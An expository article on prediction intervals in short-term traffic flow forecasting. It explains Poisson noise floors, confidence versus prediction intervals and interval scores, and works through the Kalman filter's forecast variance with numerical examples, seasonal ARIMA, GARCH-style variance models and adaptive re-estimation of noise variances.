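# Uncertainty in Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction: Kalman Filters and Learned Forecasters

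## What does a prediction interval for traffic flow claim?

Short-term traffic flow prediction estimates how many vehicles will pass a point on a road in the next few minutes, or at most in about the next hour. Transport agencies want these forecasts for signal timing, route guidance and ramp metering (signals that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time). Williams and Hoel (2003), in *Modeling and Forecasting Vehicular Traffic Flow as a Seasonal ARIMA Process*, pointed out that a control system without a forecast reacts only to current sensor readings, which amounts to assuming that current conditions will last. This assumption is poor when traffic is moving into or out of congestion.

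Most forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single number, such as 1,200 vehicles per hour. The flow will almost never be exactly 1,200, and the number alone doesn't show whether 1,500 would be surprising. A prediction interval adds this information by giving a range, stated in advance, that should contain the next observed flow with a given probability, such as 1,000 to 1,400 with a probability of 95%. An engineer can set the green time at a junction for the upper bound, so that it is too short for the queue only occasionally, instead of half the time as it would be with the point forecast. If even the lower bound exceeds what one lane can carry, it is better to postpone roadworks that would close the other lane.

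### Counts, flow rates and horizons

Flow data come mostly from detectors at fixed points. Many are inductive loops, coils of wire in the road surface that sense the metal of a passing vehicle; others use radar, infrared, sound or video. California's freeways have nearly 40,000 detectors reporting in real time, according to Caltrans' *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*. Roadside equipment typically counts vehicles over 20 or 30 seconds, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Application of Travel Time Data and Statistics to Travel Time Reliability Analyses*, and agencies then usually sum these counts into five-minute totals across all lanes in one direction. Detectors break down, and heavy rain, snow or fog degrades the video and infrared ones. Williams and Hoel developed their model for Interstate 75 in Atlanta from 15-minute observations, 13.7% of which were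 missing.

The flow rate is q = N/T, where N is the number of vehicles counted and T is the length of the count, called the aggregation interval. Traffic engineers nearly always scale it to vehicles per hour, so 300 vehicles in 15 minutes and 100 vehicles in 5 minutes are both a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour. Hall reports in *Traffic Stream Characteristics* that the 1985 *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, suggested an interval of at least 15 minutes, though some purposes call for the detail of five-minute or one-minute data.

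A forecaster working only from past flows at one site computes

V̂(t+k) = f(V(t), V(t−1), V(t−2), …),

where V(t) is the latest flow and k is the number of aggregation intervals ahead. With k = 1 this is a one-step forecast, and with any larger k a multi-step one. The aggregation interval therefore fixes the horizon of a one-step forecast as well, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Time Intervals on K-nearest Neighbors Model*, note. With 15-minute data, one step is the next quarter of an hour and a forecast an hour ahead needs four. Two papers that both report "one-step" intervals may thus have set themselves quite different tasks.

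### The uncertainty that no model removes

Even if a forecaster knew the true average flow exactly, the next count would be uncertain, because whether a particular car passes at 8:14 or 8:16 is nearly random. If vehicles arrive independently, the count in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k vehicles is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, where μ is the expected count. The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation of the count is √μ.

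At an average flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour, the expected count over 15 minutes is 300 vehicles, with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17.3. Scaled to an hourly rate, that standard deviation is about 69 vehicles per hour. Over 5 minutes, the expected count is 100 and its standard deviation is 10, which scales to 120 vehicles per hour. For an average flow of q vehicles per hour counted over T hours, the standard deviation of the flow rate is √(q/T).

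| Aggregation interval | Expected count | Standard deviation of the count | Standard deviation of the flow rate (veh/h) | 95% range around 1,200 veh/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 4.5 | 268 | ±526 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 10 | 120 | ±235 |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 17 | 69 | ±136 |
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 35 | 35 | ±68 |

Under the Poisson assumption these figures are a floor. No forecaster, however clever, can honestly state a narrower 95% interval for that road.

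Real errors are much larger than Poisson variation alone would produce. Williams and Hoel forecast 15-minute flows on the M25 motorway around London with SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a linear model of a series with repeating weekly patterns. Their one-step errors had a standard deviation of 325 vehicles per hour, at a mean flow of 2,953 across four lanes. Poisson variation at that mean would have a standard deviation of 109, so it accounts for only about a ninth of the error variance. On Interstate 75, the errors came to 138 vehicles per hour per lane, compared with a Poisson figure of 34. The rest comes from unusual traffic and model error. On one M25 morning in their test data, the flow was about 2,000 vehicles per hour below normal from 8:00 to 10:45, a drop far too large for Poisson variation to explain.

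The floor no longer holds where drivers stop being independent. TU Delft's *Headway models*, a set of course notes, attributes the failure at high flows to the minimum gap that drivers keep. Once many cars are following the one ahead, they arrive at more regular intervals, and the variance of the count falls below its mean. Downstream of a traffic light, bunches of cars alternate with empty road, and the variance rises above the mean.

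The space needed in a left-turn lane depends on the variance of arrivals as well as their average, as an example in TU Delft's *Microscopic flow characteristics* shows. The lane must hold the cars that arrive during a 50-second red light, five on average, in 95% of cycles. If arrivals are Poisson, it needs room for 9 cars. For the same average, it needs room for about 7 if the variance is half the mean and 10 if the variance is one and a half times the mean. Dividing the variance of observed counts by their mean is a quick check on which case applies, and a ratio near 1 suits the Poisson model.

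### An interval for the mean is not an interval for the next count

Suppose now that a detector has recorded the 8:00 flow on eight past Tuesdays, with a mean of 1,200 vehicles per hour and a standard deviation of 80, and that such flows are roughly normally distributed. How well do these data locate the long-run Tuesday average? An average of eight values varies less than a single value by a factor of √8, so the 95% interval for it is

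1,200 ± 2.36 × 80/√8, or about ±67.

(The multiplier is 2.36, not the familiar 1.96, because eight values pin down the standard deviation only loosely.) This is a confidence interval, and it concerns a quantity that no detector will ever record. The flow next Tuesday will carry the full scatter of a single day on top of the doubt about the average, and its 95% prediction interval is

1,200 ± 2.36 × 80 × √(1 + 1/8), or about ±201.

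More data narrows the confidence interval far more than the prediction interval. With 800 Tuesdays (about fifteen years of data, assuming the road didn't change), the confidence interval would shrink to about ±6, while the prediction interval would level off at ±157.

If the ±67 were used as a range for next Tuesday's flow, it would contain the actual flow about 54% of the time, not 95%. Liu and colleagues appear to have made this mistake. Their interval formula looks like one for a mean, and the share of flows outside their 95% intervals rose from about 5% to about 75% as they averaged over more past cases. Traffic papers also often use "confidence interval" for both confidence intervals and prediction intervals, which makes the two easier to confuse. *CONTINA* (2025), for instance, has "confidence interval" in its full title but is about ranges for future traffic demand, which are prediction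 intervals. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (2025) describes how statisticians who pool clinical trials in medicine have also had to argue for routinely reporting prediction intervals beside the usual confidence intervals.

### Coverage, width and the interval score

The nominal level of a prediction interval, written 1 − α, is the stated probability that the interval will contain the observed flow, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Without a nominal level, the flows that fall outside a range can still be counted, but there is no expected count to compare with the result. In *Short-term traffic flow uncertainty prediction using an improved grey prediction model*, Song and Qin calculated upper and lower limits for flows on a freeway in Edmonton by extrapolating the forecaster's past positive and negative errors separately. They acknowledge that these limits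 cannot be given a confidence level, because the method is not based on a statistical distribution.

Coverage is the share of observed flows that fell inside their intervals. Some papers, such as *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026), call it prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. The traffic literature often reports its complement, the kickoff percentage, which should be close to 5% for 95% intervals. Coverage describes a long run of forecasts, because a single interval either contains the flow or does not. In twenty independent 95% intervals, the chance of at least one miss is 64%, so deciding how many misses are too many takes a statistical test.

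High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from zero to the road's capacity will nearly always contain the observed flow. The second measure is therefore mean width, the average of U − L, where U and L are the upper and lower bounds. Some traffic papers instead use the width-to-flow ratio, which divides each width by the flow observed at that time before averaging. This allows comparison between large and small roads, but quiet hours can dominate the average. An interval 120 vehicles per hour wide around a night flow of 60 has a ratio of 2, while one 400 wide around a peak flow of 2,000 has a ratio of only 0.2, even though the peak interval may cause more problems.

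Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, provided the terms for weighing the two measures against each other. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it depends on both the forecasts and the observations. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, which depends on the forecasts alone. They recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

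One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. Each day it drew a new mean from a normal distribution with variance 1, then drew an outcome around that mean, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the day's mean, while a "climatological" forecaster issued the same long-run distribution, with variance 2, every day. Both were calibrated in the usual sense, but the climatological forecaster's 95% intervals would be about 40% wider. A traffic forecaster would be doing the same thing by quoting the historical range for Tuesdays at 8:00 without looking at that morning's detector data.

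The interval score, also called the Winkler score, puts coverage and width into one number. In the lower-is-better form that scoringrules' *interval_score* implements for users of the Python language, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the observation misses),

with a distance of zero for a hit. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. Take the prediction interval for next Tuesday, 999 to 1,401. If the flow turns out to be 1,300, the score is just the width, 402. At 1,450 the observation misses by 49, and the score is 402 + 40 × 49 = 2,362. The mistaken interval of ±67 looks better at only 134 wide, but the flow of 1,300 lies 33 above its upper bound and brings its score to 1,454.

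The factor 2/α ensures that a forecaster minimizes her expected score by stating the bounds she believes. Raising the upper bound by one vehicle per hour always adds one point to the score, and it removes 2/α points whenever the flow lies above the bound. These effects balance on average when the chance of exceeding the bound is α/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

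### Where the spread comes from

The width of a prediction interval needs to change during the day because traffic flow is heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance changes over time. Even if counts varied only by Poisson chance, their variance would grow with the flow. A fixed interval of ±136 vehicles per hour, correct for 15-minute counts at a flow of 1,200, would contain practically every count at a night flow of 300 but only about 81% of them at a peak flow of 2,700. In *Modeling traffic volatility dynamics in an urban network*, Kamarianakis, Kanas and Prastacos observed that existing methods concentrated on the level of flow and treated the variance as constant. They modelled the variance itself, aiming to get better intervals.

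Forecasters also distinguish uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the traffic itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. In the eight Tuesdays, the day-to-day scatter of 80 is aleatoric, and the doubt about the true average, ±67, is epistemic. Observing more Tuesdays reduces only the epistemic part. The boundary between the two depends on what the forecaster knows. For example, a fixture list makes much of the surge before a football match predictable, when a model would otherwise have to treat it as random.

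Methods differ most in how they obtain a spread. One family assumes a model of the noise and derives the interval from it. The main example is the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate and the variance of that estimate with each new observation. Guo, Huang and Williams (2014), in *Adaptive Kalman filter approach for stochastic short-term traffic flow rate prediction*, used this approach to produce both forecasts and intervals from 15-minute flows. The interval comes with the forecast, but it will be wrong if the assumed noise is wrong. The other family is learned forecasters, usually neural networks, which fit a mapping from past flows to future ones without an explicit noise model. Most research on traffic prediction is still about point forecasts, according to *CONTINA*, and a network trained to produce one gives no spread unless its designers train it to do so or add one afterwards.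 For both families, it still has to be checked whether intervals labelled 95% contain 95% of the flows, both at rush hour and at night.

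## How does a Kalman filter produce a forecast and its variance?

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, uses a series of noisy observations to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Okutani and Stephanedes (1984) applied it to traffic volume in *Dynamic prediction of traffic volume through Kalman filtering theory*, using data from the street network of Nagoya, Japan. They forecast the volume on one street, or link, from data on several links, and used the latest forecast error to correct the prediction parameters. The average error was below 9% and the largest was below 30%. Their two models performed up to 80% better than UTCS-2, the forecasting method of an earlier American signal-control project.

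These percentages measure forecast errors after the traffic has been observed. A Kalman filter also computes the variance of its forecast error before each observation arrives, and simple arithmetic turns that variance into a prediction interval.

### The state-space model

The filter needs a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

x(t) = F x(t−1) + w(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the state, which no detector records, and y is the observed flow. F describes how the state carries over from one aggregation interval to the next, and H relates the state to the observation. The process noise w, with variance Q, is the unpredictable change in the state, and the measurement noise v, with variance R, is the error in the observation. Both have a mean of zero. When the state has several components, such as the flows on several links, x becomes a vector and F, H, Q and R become matrices.

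van Lint and Djukic (2012), in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Traffic Management and Control*, introduce the idea with a room whose temperature drifts at random while an imprecise thermometer measures it. The same equations work for traffic if the drifting quantity is the underlying level of flow, meaning the average rate at which vehicles are arriving at that moment. Statisticians call this the local-level model. F and H are both 1, so the level stays where it was apart from the process noise, and each observed flow is the level plus measurement noise.

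"Measurement noise" is a slightly misleading name, because it covers the random arrival of vehicles as well as detector faults. If Q = 900 and R = 4,900 for 15-minute flows expressed in vehicles per hour, the level moves by about 30 vehicles per hour (one standard deviation) from one quarter-hour to the next, and the observed flow scatters around it by about 70. Poisson arrivals alone would give a standard deviation of 69 at a flow of 1,200, so this R allows very little for detector faults.

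### Predict, then update

Between observations the filter stores only an estimate of the state, x̂, and the variance of that estimate's error, P. It doesn't need the history of past flows. A superscript minus marks values before the new observation and a superscript plus marks values after it.

The predict step carries both forward by one interval:

x̂⁻(t) = F x̂⁺(t−1)

P⁻(t) = F P⁺(t−1) Fᵀ + Q

(The superscript T denotes a matrix transpose, which can be ignored for single numbers.) The filter uses the model to move the estimate forward, and adds Q to its variance because the state may have changed since the last estimate. The forecast of the flow is H x̂⁻.

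When the flow arrives, its difference from the forecast is the innovation, e = y − H x̂⁻. Substituting the model's expression for y gives

e = H(x − x̂⁻) + v,

so the innovation contains the error in the estimated state and the fresh measurement noise. The two are independent, which means that their variances add:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R.

S is the innovation variance. The update step then uses the innovation to correct the estimate:

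K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x̂⁺ = x̂⁻ + K e

P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻

where I is the identity matrix, or simply 1 in the local-level model.

The Kalman gain, K, is the share of the difference between the observation and the forecast that goes into the new estimate. K minimizes the error variance of that estimate. In the local-level model, the new estimate is a weighted average of the forecast, with error variance P⁻, and the observation, with error variance R. Giving the observation a weight of K produces an error variance of (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R). If the observations are noisy compared with the forecast, K is small and the estimate stays close to the forecast. If the level changes a lot, K approaches 1 and the filter nearly repeats the last observed flow.

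If the noise is normally distributed, so is the innovation, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The 95% prediction interval for the next flow is therefore

H x̂⁻ ± 1.96√S.

A prediction interval for the next observed flow must account for R as well as P. The error bounds in the tutorial by van Lint and Djukic, about two times √P, are confidence intervals for the state. Filter software typically returns P along with the estimate, so it is easy to use P alone by mistake.

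The right variance also depends on what the modeller chose as the state. Emami, Sarvi and Bagloee (2019), in *Using Kalman filter algorithm for short-term traffic flow prediction*, took the total number of vehicles approaching a junction as the state. Their observations were counts of the connected vehicles among these, which transmit their position and speed. An interval for the total flow would therefore come from P⁻, and an interval for the next count of connected vehicles would come from S.

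### The example in numbers

Suppose a detector has just been switched on and the flow is unknown. P is usually set very high at the start, here to 1,000,000, and the observations reduce it. With Q = 900 and R = 4,900, the variances develop as follows.

| Flows observed so far | P⁻ | S | Gain K | 95% interval (veh/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,004,900 | 0.995 | ±1,965 |
| 1 | 5,776 | 10,676 | 0.541 | ±203 |
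| 2 | 3,551 | 8,451 | 0.420 | ±180 |
| 3 | 2,959 | 7,859 | 0.377 | ±174 |
| 4 | 2,745 | 7,645 | 0.359 | ±171 |
| Many | 2,598 | 7,498 | 0.346 | ±170 |

After about an hour, the interval has practically reached its final width. That width is the point at which the variance removed by each update equals the variance Q added by the next prediction. Writing this balance out gives (P⁻)² − Q P⁻ − Q R = 0, whose positive solution is

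P⁻ = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR))/2 ≈ 2,598.

Adding R gives S ≈ 7,498. Its square root is 86.6, so the interval is about ±170 (1.96 × 86.6). If the level were known exactly, only R would contribute to the variance, and the interval would be ±137. The filter's interval is wider because the filter has to estimate a changing level from noisy flows.

Suppose the settled filter forecasts 1,200 vehicles per hour, with an interval from 1,030 to 1,370. The detector then records 1,400, which is outside the interval. The innovation is 200, or 2.3 standard deviations. The filter adds 0.346 × 200 to its estimate, raising it to about 1,269, with variance P⁺ ≈ 1,698. It thus treats about a third of the innovation as a real rise in the level and the rest as chance arrivals. The next forecast is 1,269, with an interval from 1,100 to 1,439.

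A range of ±1.96√P⁻, or ±100, for the next flow would contain about 75% of the flows instead of 95%, even if every model assumption held.

### Forecasts further ahead

To forecast several intervals ahead, the filter repeats the predict step without an update. In the local-level model the forecast stays at 1,269 for every horizon, while each extra step adds Q to the variance. For k steps ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

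P⁺ + kQ + R.

One step ahead, the forecast variance is 1,698 + 900 + 4,900 = 7,498, as before. Four steps ahead, which is an hour with 15-minute data, it is 1,698 + 3,600 + 4,900 = 10,198. The interval is then ±198, from 1,071 to 1,467. It widens by only 28 vehicles per hour on each side because the largest term in the variance, the arrival noise R, is added only once however far ahead the forecast is.

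The same arithmetic handles missing data. If a detector fails to report, the filter skips the update, and P keeps growing until the next observation. After three missing quarter-hours, the interval for the fourth is ±198. This is useful on a road like Interstate 75, whose data has many gaps.

### When the interval is correct

The interval contains the next flow with a probability of exactly 95% if all of the following hold:

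- The two linear equations describe the traffic, with the right F and H.
- The process and measurement noise have a mean of zero and are independent of each other and from one interval to the next.
- Both are normally distributed, with the values of Q and R that the filter uses.
- The starting estimate has a normally distributed error with the stated variance, or the filter has run long enough for the start not to matter.

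Under these conditions, the 95% holds at every step, at night as well as at rush hour, not just on average. If normality fails but the other conditions hold, S is still the correct variance of the innovation, but the share of flows within 1.96√S of the forecast can differ from 95%. For an arbitrary distribution with that variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 74%.

van Lint and Djukic remark that few real processes meet such assumptions, though they still find the filter useful. For intervals, the more practical matter is what S leaves out when an assumption fails.

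**Estimated parameters.** Nobody knows Q and R, so forecasters estimate them from past data and then run the filter as if the estimates were exact. Rodríguez and Ruiz (2010), in *Bootstrap Prediction Mean Squared Errors of Unobserved States*, point out that the filter's variances therefore underestimate the true ones. Errors in the two directions don't cancel, because in the example, estimates of Q and R that are both 20% too low would reduce coverage from 95% to 92%, while estimates 20% too high would raise it to only 96.8%. The paper corrects the variance with a bootstrap, which generates many artificial series, re-estimates the parameters on each and adds the resulting spread to the variance. This correction is probably small with months of detector data and two parameters. It matters more for a new detector or a model with dozens of parameters.

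A badly wrong noise variance does much more damage, which may be hard to see from the point forecasts. In an invented example, van Lint and Djukic tracked a cyclist over ten hours from imprecise hourly estimates of location. The actual errors in these estimates were around 5.5 km, but they first assumed a standard deviation of 3 km, then 1 km. Lowering the assumed value from 3 to 1 km raised the typical error of the filtered location from 4.4 to 5.2 km, while the number of true locations within the 95% bounds fell from ten of eleven (91%) to four (36%).

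The local-level model has the wrong dynamics for a morning peak. Suppose the flow rises by 100 vehicles per hour every quarter-hour, as it might between 6:00 and 9:00. Each forecast starts from an estimate that has only partly caught up, and the lag settles at 100/0.346, or about 289 vehicles per hour. An interval of ±170 around a forecast that low would contain only about 8% of the flows. S does not include this error because the model assumes its forecasts have no systematic error.

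The usual approach is to remove the predictable pattern first. van Lint and Djukic describe a method by Ashok and Ben-Akiva for estimating trips between origins and destinations, in which the state is the deviation from a historical pattern for that time of day. The historical pattern already includes the peak, so the filter only has to track deviations from that pattern. SARIMA, the seasonal model that Williams and Hoel used, does much the same by taking weekly differences, and it can also be written as a state-space model.

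Crashes, closures and football matches produce heavy tails, with deviations that would be nearly impossible under a normal distribution. Rodriguez and Ruiz (2009), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals in state–space models*, criticize standard Kalman intervals for assuming normal innovations and ignoring parameter error. Their earlier paper also uses the bootstrap, so that the interval does not have to rely on the normal distribution's factor of 1.96.

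**Flows below zero.** A normal distribution assigns some probability to negative flows, which are impossible. At a night flow of 100 vehicles per hour, the example's interval would run from −70 to 270. Cutting it off at zero fixes the lower bound, but the upper bound is still much too high, because Poisson variation at that flow has a standard deviation of only 20. Van Lint and Djukic say that normal noise makes no sense for such counts, particularly when the average is small. Working with deviations from a historical pattern also helps, since a deviation can be negative. Another option is to filter the square root of the count, whose variance for Poisson arrivals is nearly constant except at the lowest flows.

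### Filters used only for point forecasts

Many papers on traffic flow run a Kalman filter but evaluate only its point forecasts. *Traffic Flow Prediction using Kalman Filtering Technique* (Kumar, 2017) is a clear example. Kumar counted vehicles on an arterial road in Vellore, India, from 7:00 to 11:00 on three consecutive days. He calculated F from the first day's flows, as the ratio of each five-minute flow to the previous one, and used the second day's flows as observations to forecast the third day's. The algorithm computes the variances P⁻ and P⁺ at every step, but only to obtain the gain. Kumar reports a mean absolute percentage error of 10.56%, or 10.23% when the filter used the third day's flows as they came in.

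The variances in the first version could not have been used to build a forecast interval. The filter corrected its estimates towards the second day's traffic, so P describes uncertainty about that day and omits the difference between one day and the next. In the second version, two or three flows should have fallen outside the 95% intervals for the 48 forecasts, and this would have been quick to check. Kumar gives no values for Q and R, so readers cannot reconstruct the intervals.

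Emami and colleagues also give the full equations, including the variances, and report four measures of point accuracy. *Short Duration Traffic Flow Prediction Using Kalman Filtering* (2022) reports a mean absolute percentage error of 14.62% for five-minute counts in Dhaka, but no interval. In *Explainable AI for high-risk applications*, Doroshenko and Savchuk compared a one-dimensional Kalman filter with five other methods on Californian detector data, using point accuracy and correlation. They argue that traffic systems should be open to audit, and a stated uncertainty would seem an obvious help with that.

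Work on improving the filter has often aimed for better forecasting performance. In *Hybrid dual Kalman filtering model for short-term traffic flow forecasting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) modelled the discrepancy between an ordinary Kalman filter and a random walk and used it to correct the forecast. In *Noise-identified kalman filter for short-term traffic flow forecasting*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) argued that the classic filter removes useful signal along with the noise, and changed it to preserve the signal. Both papers report outperforming other forecasting methods.

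A Kalman filter can produce good point forecasts with the wrong variance. In the local-level model, the settled gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. Dividing both by ten, to 90 and 490, leaves the gain at 0.346 and every later forecast unchanged, but narrows the interval from ±170 to ±54. Multiplying the original values by ten gives the same forecasts with an interval of ±537. Tuning Q and R to minimize percentage error therefore determines only their ratio. To set their size, the forecaster has to compare S with the observed innovations.

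Forecasters have little reason to use this particular filter for point forecasts alone. Once the gain settles, each new forecast is 35% of the latest flow plus 65% of the previous forecast. This is simple exponential smoothing, which needs one spreadsheet formula and no noise model. The state-space version adds the variance and a systematic way to handle start-up and missing data.

### The width does not respond to surprises

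In the update equations, the observed flow y appears only in the line for the estimate. The lines for P⁻, S, K and P⁺ use F, H, Q and R but not y. When F, H, Q and R are fixed, as in the example, an engineer could calculate the width of every interval for the next year before the detector records any data.

The flow of 1,400 fell outside its interval, but the next interval is still ±170, as it would have been if the detector had recorded exactly 1,200. This is correct if the variances are known and constant, because the size of the last error then doesn't help predict the size of the next one. Under the same condition, an innovation of 200 or more should occur about once in 48 quarter-hours, or twice a day.

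But traffic doesn't have constant variances. Suppose a crash upstream cuts the flow from 1,200 to 600 vehicles per hour and holds it there. Ignoring further noise, the next four forecasts are too high by 600, 392, 256 and 168 vehicles per hour. The filter's intervals stay at ±170 throughout, so the first three miss the flow and the fourth only just contains it. The first error is almost seven standard deviations, which should practically never happen under the model.

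Emami and colleagues tested a similar situation in a traffic simulator. They estimated the noise variances from data without sudden changes, then abruptly raised the flow to about double on two occasions. Their forecasts followed the surges reasonably well because the number of connected vehicles rose with the total. But any interval built from those fixed variances would have stayed the same width, even though doubling the flow raises the Poisson standard deviation by about 41%.

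A partial exception occurs when the state consists of weights on recent flows, because H then contains the flows themselves and the interval's width varies with them. Suppose the forecast is the latest flow times a weight near 1, and the variance of that weight is 0.0018. At a latest flow of 1,200, S is 1,200² × 0.0018 + 4,900, which gives an interval of ±170 as before. At 1,400 it is ±180, and at 1,000 it is ±160. Wider intervals at higher flows are an improvement, but the width still doesn't follow the size of the errors. If the forecast was 1,200, flows of 1,400 and 1,000 miss it by the same amount, yet the next interval widens after 1,400 and narrows after 1,000. For the width to follow the errors, the filter has to re-estimate Q and R from its recent innovations, which makes it an adaptive Kalman filter.

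## How does an adaptive Kalman filter adjust its intervals when traffic becomes volatile?

The filter in the crash example kept its interval at ±170 vehicles per hour throughout because its variances were fixed. Researchers have made the interval adapt in two ways. One is to model the variance separately, so that a large error raises it for the next quarter-hour. The other is to re-estimate the noise variances Q and R from recent innovations. Guo and colleagues used both in 2014.

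### Removing the weekly pattern

A variance model works on forecast errors, which shouldn't contain anything that a calendar could have predicted. The seasonal model of Williams and Hoel removes the weekly pattern by using V(t) − V(t−672), the difference between the present flow and the flow at the same time a week earlier. The lag is 672 because a week has 672 quarter-hours.

SARIMA requires a series whose mean and covariances stay the same over time. Subtracting the previous observation, the more usual choice for other series, doesn't achieve this for traffic. Flow reliably rises before the morning peak and falls after it, so the expected difference is positive at 6:30 and negative at 9:30. Subtracting the flow at the same time a week earlier comes close, although holidays disturb these weekly differences, and the Interstate 75 data included Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year.

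Writing e for the one-step forecast error, the forecast is

V̂(t+1) = V(t−671) + φ[V(t) − V(t−672)] − θ e(t) − Θ e(t−671) + θΘ e(t−672).

This is easier to understand in two parts. The first is an average of past flows at that time of the week, with a weight of 1 − Θ on last week and steadily smaller weights on earlier weeks. Θ was 0.85 on both roads, so last week counts for 15% and the last four weeks together for 48%. The second part forecasts the deviation D from that average:

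D̂(t+1) = φ D(t) − θ e(t).

On the M25, φ was 0.88 and θ was 0.54. When the flow suddenly departs from normal, D and e are equal, so the model carries 34% of the departure into the next forecast. On Interstate 75, where φ was 0.95 and θ was 0.15, it carries 80%.

In a simplified version of the M25 morning when flow was about 2,000 vehicles per hour below normal, the drop comes at once and lasts, and successive forecasts are too high by 2,000, 1,320, 953, 755, 648 and 590. A constant 95% interval based on the model's error standard deviation of 325 is ±637, so it would miss the first five observed flows. The drop also lowers the following week's average for those quarter-hours by 300 (15% of 2,000).

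### A variance that follows the errors

GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity) comes from finance, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), computes the next variance from the last squared error and the last variance:

h(t+1) = ω + a e(t)² + b h(t).

Here h serves as the innovation variance S, and the interval is V̂ ± 1.96√h. (Textbooks write α and β for a and b, but α already stands for one minus the nominal level.) If a + b is below 1, the variance tends to return to a long-run value of ω/(1 − a − b).

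Take ω = 750, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. The long-run variance is 750/0.1 = 7,500, practically the same as in the local-level example, so the interval starts at ±170. The flow then misses its forecast by 200:

h = 750 + 0.2 × 200² + 0.7 × 7,500 = 14,000.

The next interval is ±232. If the next forecast is exact, the variance falls to 10,550 and the interval to ±201. With errors of ordinary size, the variance's excess over 7,500 shrinks by only 10% per quarter-hour on average, so it takes about an hour and forty minutes to halve.

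The equation does not account for the randomness of vehicle arrivals, so its intervals can be too narrow. After three exact forecasts in a row, h falls from 7,500 to about 4,200 and the interval narrows to ±127, which is less than the ±136 needed to cover Poisson variation alone at 1,200 vehicles per hour. Three exact forecasts are unlikely, but three small errors have nearly the same effect. The forecaster can prevent this by keeping h at or above the Poisson variance.

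### Two filters in layers

GARCH looks unlike anything a Kalman filter handles, but a substitution changes its form. Let ν(t) = e(t)² − h(t), the amount by which the squared error exceeds its expected value. Replacing h with e² − ν gives

e(t+1)² = ω + (a + b) e(t)² + ν(t+1) − b ν(t).

This is an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model of the squared errors, the same type of model that SARIMA applies to the deviations. It has a state-space form, so a second Kalman filter can take the squared innovations of the flow-forecasting filter as its observations and forecast the variance for the next interval.

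Guo built a system of this kind for 15-minute flows in the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Estimation and Prediction of Univariate Vehicular Traffic Condition Series* (2005). Exponential smoothing maintains the weekly average, one Kalman filter handles the deviations from it, and another handles the GARCH part. When an observation is missing, the system substitutes its own forecast and updates nothing. Guo tested it on data from four regions. In *Real-Time Short-Term Traffic Speed Level Forecasting and Uncertainty Quantification* (2010), Guo and Williams applied layered filters to traffic speeds, one station at a time. They judged the forecasts and intervals "workable" and recommended trying a stochastic volatility model, in which the variance has a random component of its own.

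If ω, a and b were known, the GARCH equation would give the variance directly and the second filter would be unnecessary. A filter becomes useful when the coefficients themselves are the state, because it can then adjust them as traffic changes. But ν fits a Kalman filter's assumptions badly. If the errors are normal, ν has a variance of 2h², which changes constantly, and its distribution is very skewed, since a squared error cannot be negative but can be many times h. A linear filter can also forecast a negative variance, so the program needs an explicit rule to prevent that.

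The dissertation also applied the square root transformation, which gives a Poisson count a standard deviation of about 0.5 at nearly any flow. For an expected count of 300 in 15 minutes, the 95% range of the square root is 17.32 ± 0.98. Squaring the endpoints and multiplying by four gives 1,068 to 1,340 vehicles per hour. For an expected count of 25 at night, the same steps give 65 to 143 vehicles per hour, so the interval narrows automatically and stays above zero.

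### Re-estimating Q and R

An adaptive Kalman filter, in the stricter sense, re-estimates its noise variances. Traffic papers also use "adaptive" more loosely. *Adaptive Seasonal Time Series Models for Forecasting Short-Term Traffic Flow* uses a Kalman filter and two simpler algorithms to keep the coefficients of a seasonal model up to date, so the model doesn't need periodic refitting at every site.

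The usual starting point is the average of the last m squared innovations, where m is the memory size:

Ĉ = (1/m) Σ e(t−i)², for i = 0 to m−1.

If the filter has the right variances, Ĉ should be close to S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R. Subtracting the part that comes from the state leaves an estimate of the measurement noise:

R̂ = Ĉ − H P⁻ Hᵀ.

The process noise estimate comes from the corrections K e that the filter makes to its state. Once the filter has settled, these corrections have variance Q, so

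Q̂ = K Ĉ Kᵀ.

In the local-level example, the innovation variance is 7,498, P⁻ is 2,598 and the gain is 0.346. From these, the formulas give 4,900 and about 900, which match the values used to set up the example.

Updating Q from a sliding window of innovations is one of the most common approaches, according to *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026). Myers and Tapley (1976), in *Adaptive sequential estimation with unknown noise statistics*, developed a limited-memory method for tracking a satellite in low orbit. It estimates both the mean and the variance of the noise, so it can also correct a systematic error. Leon Ojeda, Kibangou and Canudas de Wit (2013), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Multi-Step ahead Traffic Flow Prediction*, applied the Myers–Tapley formulas to traffic on the ring road south of Grenoble.

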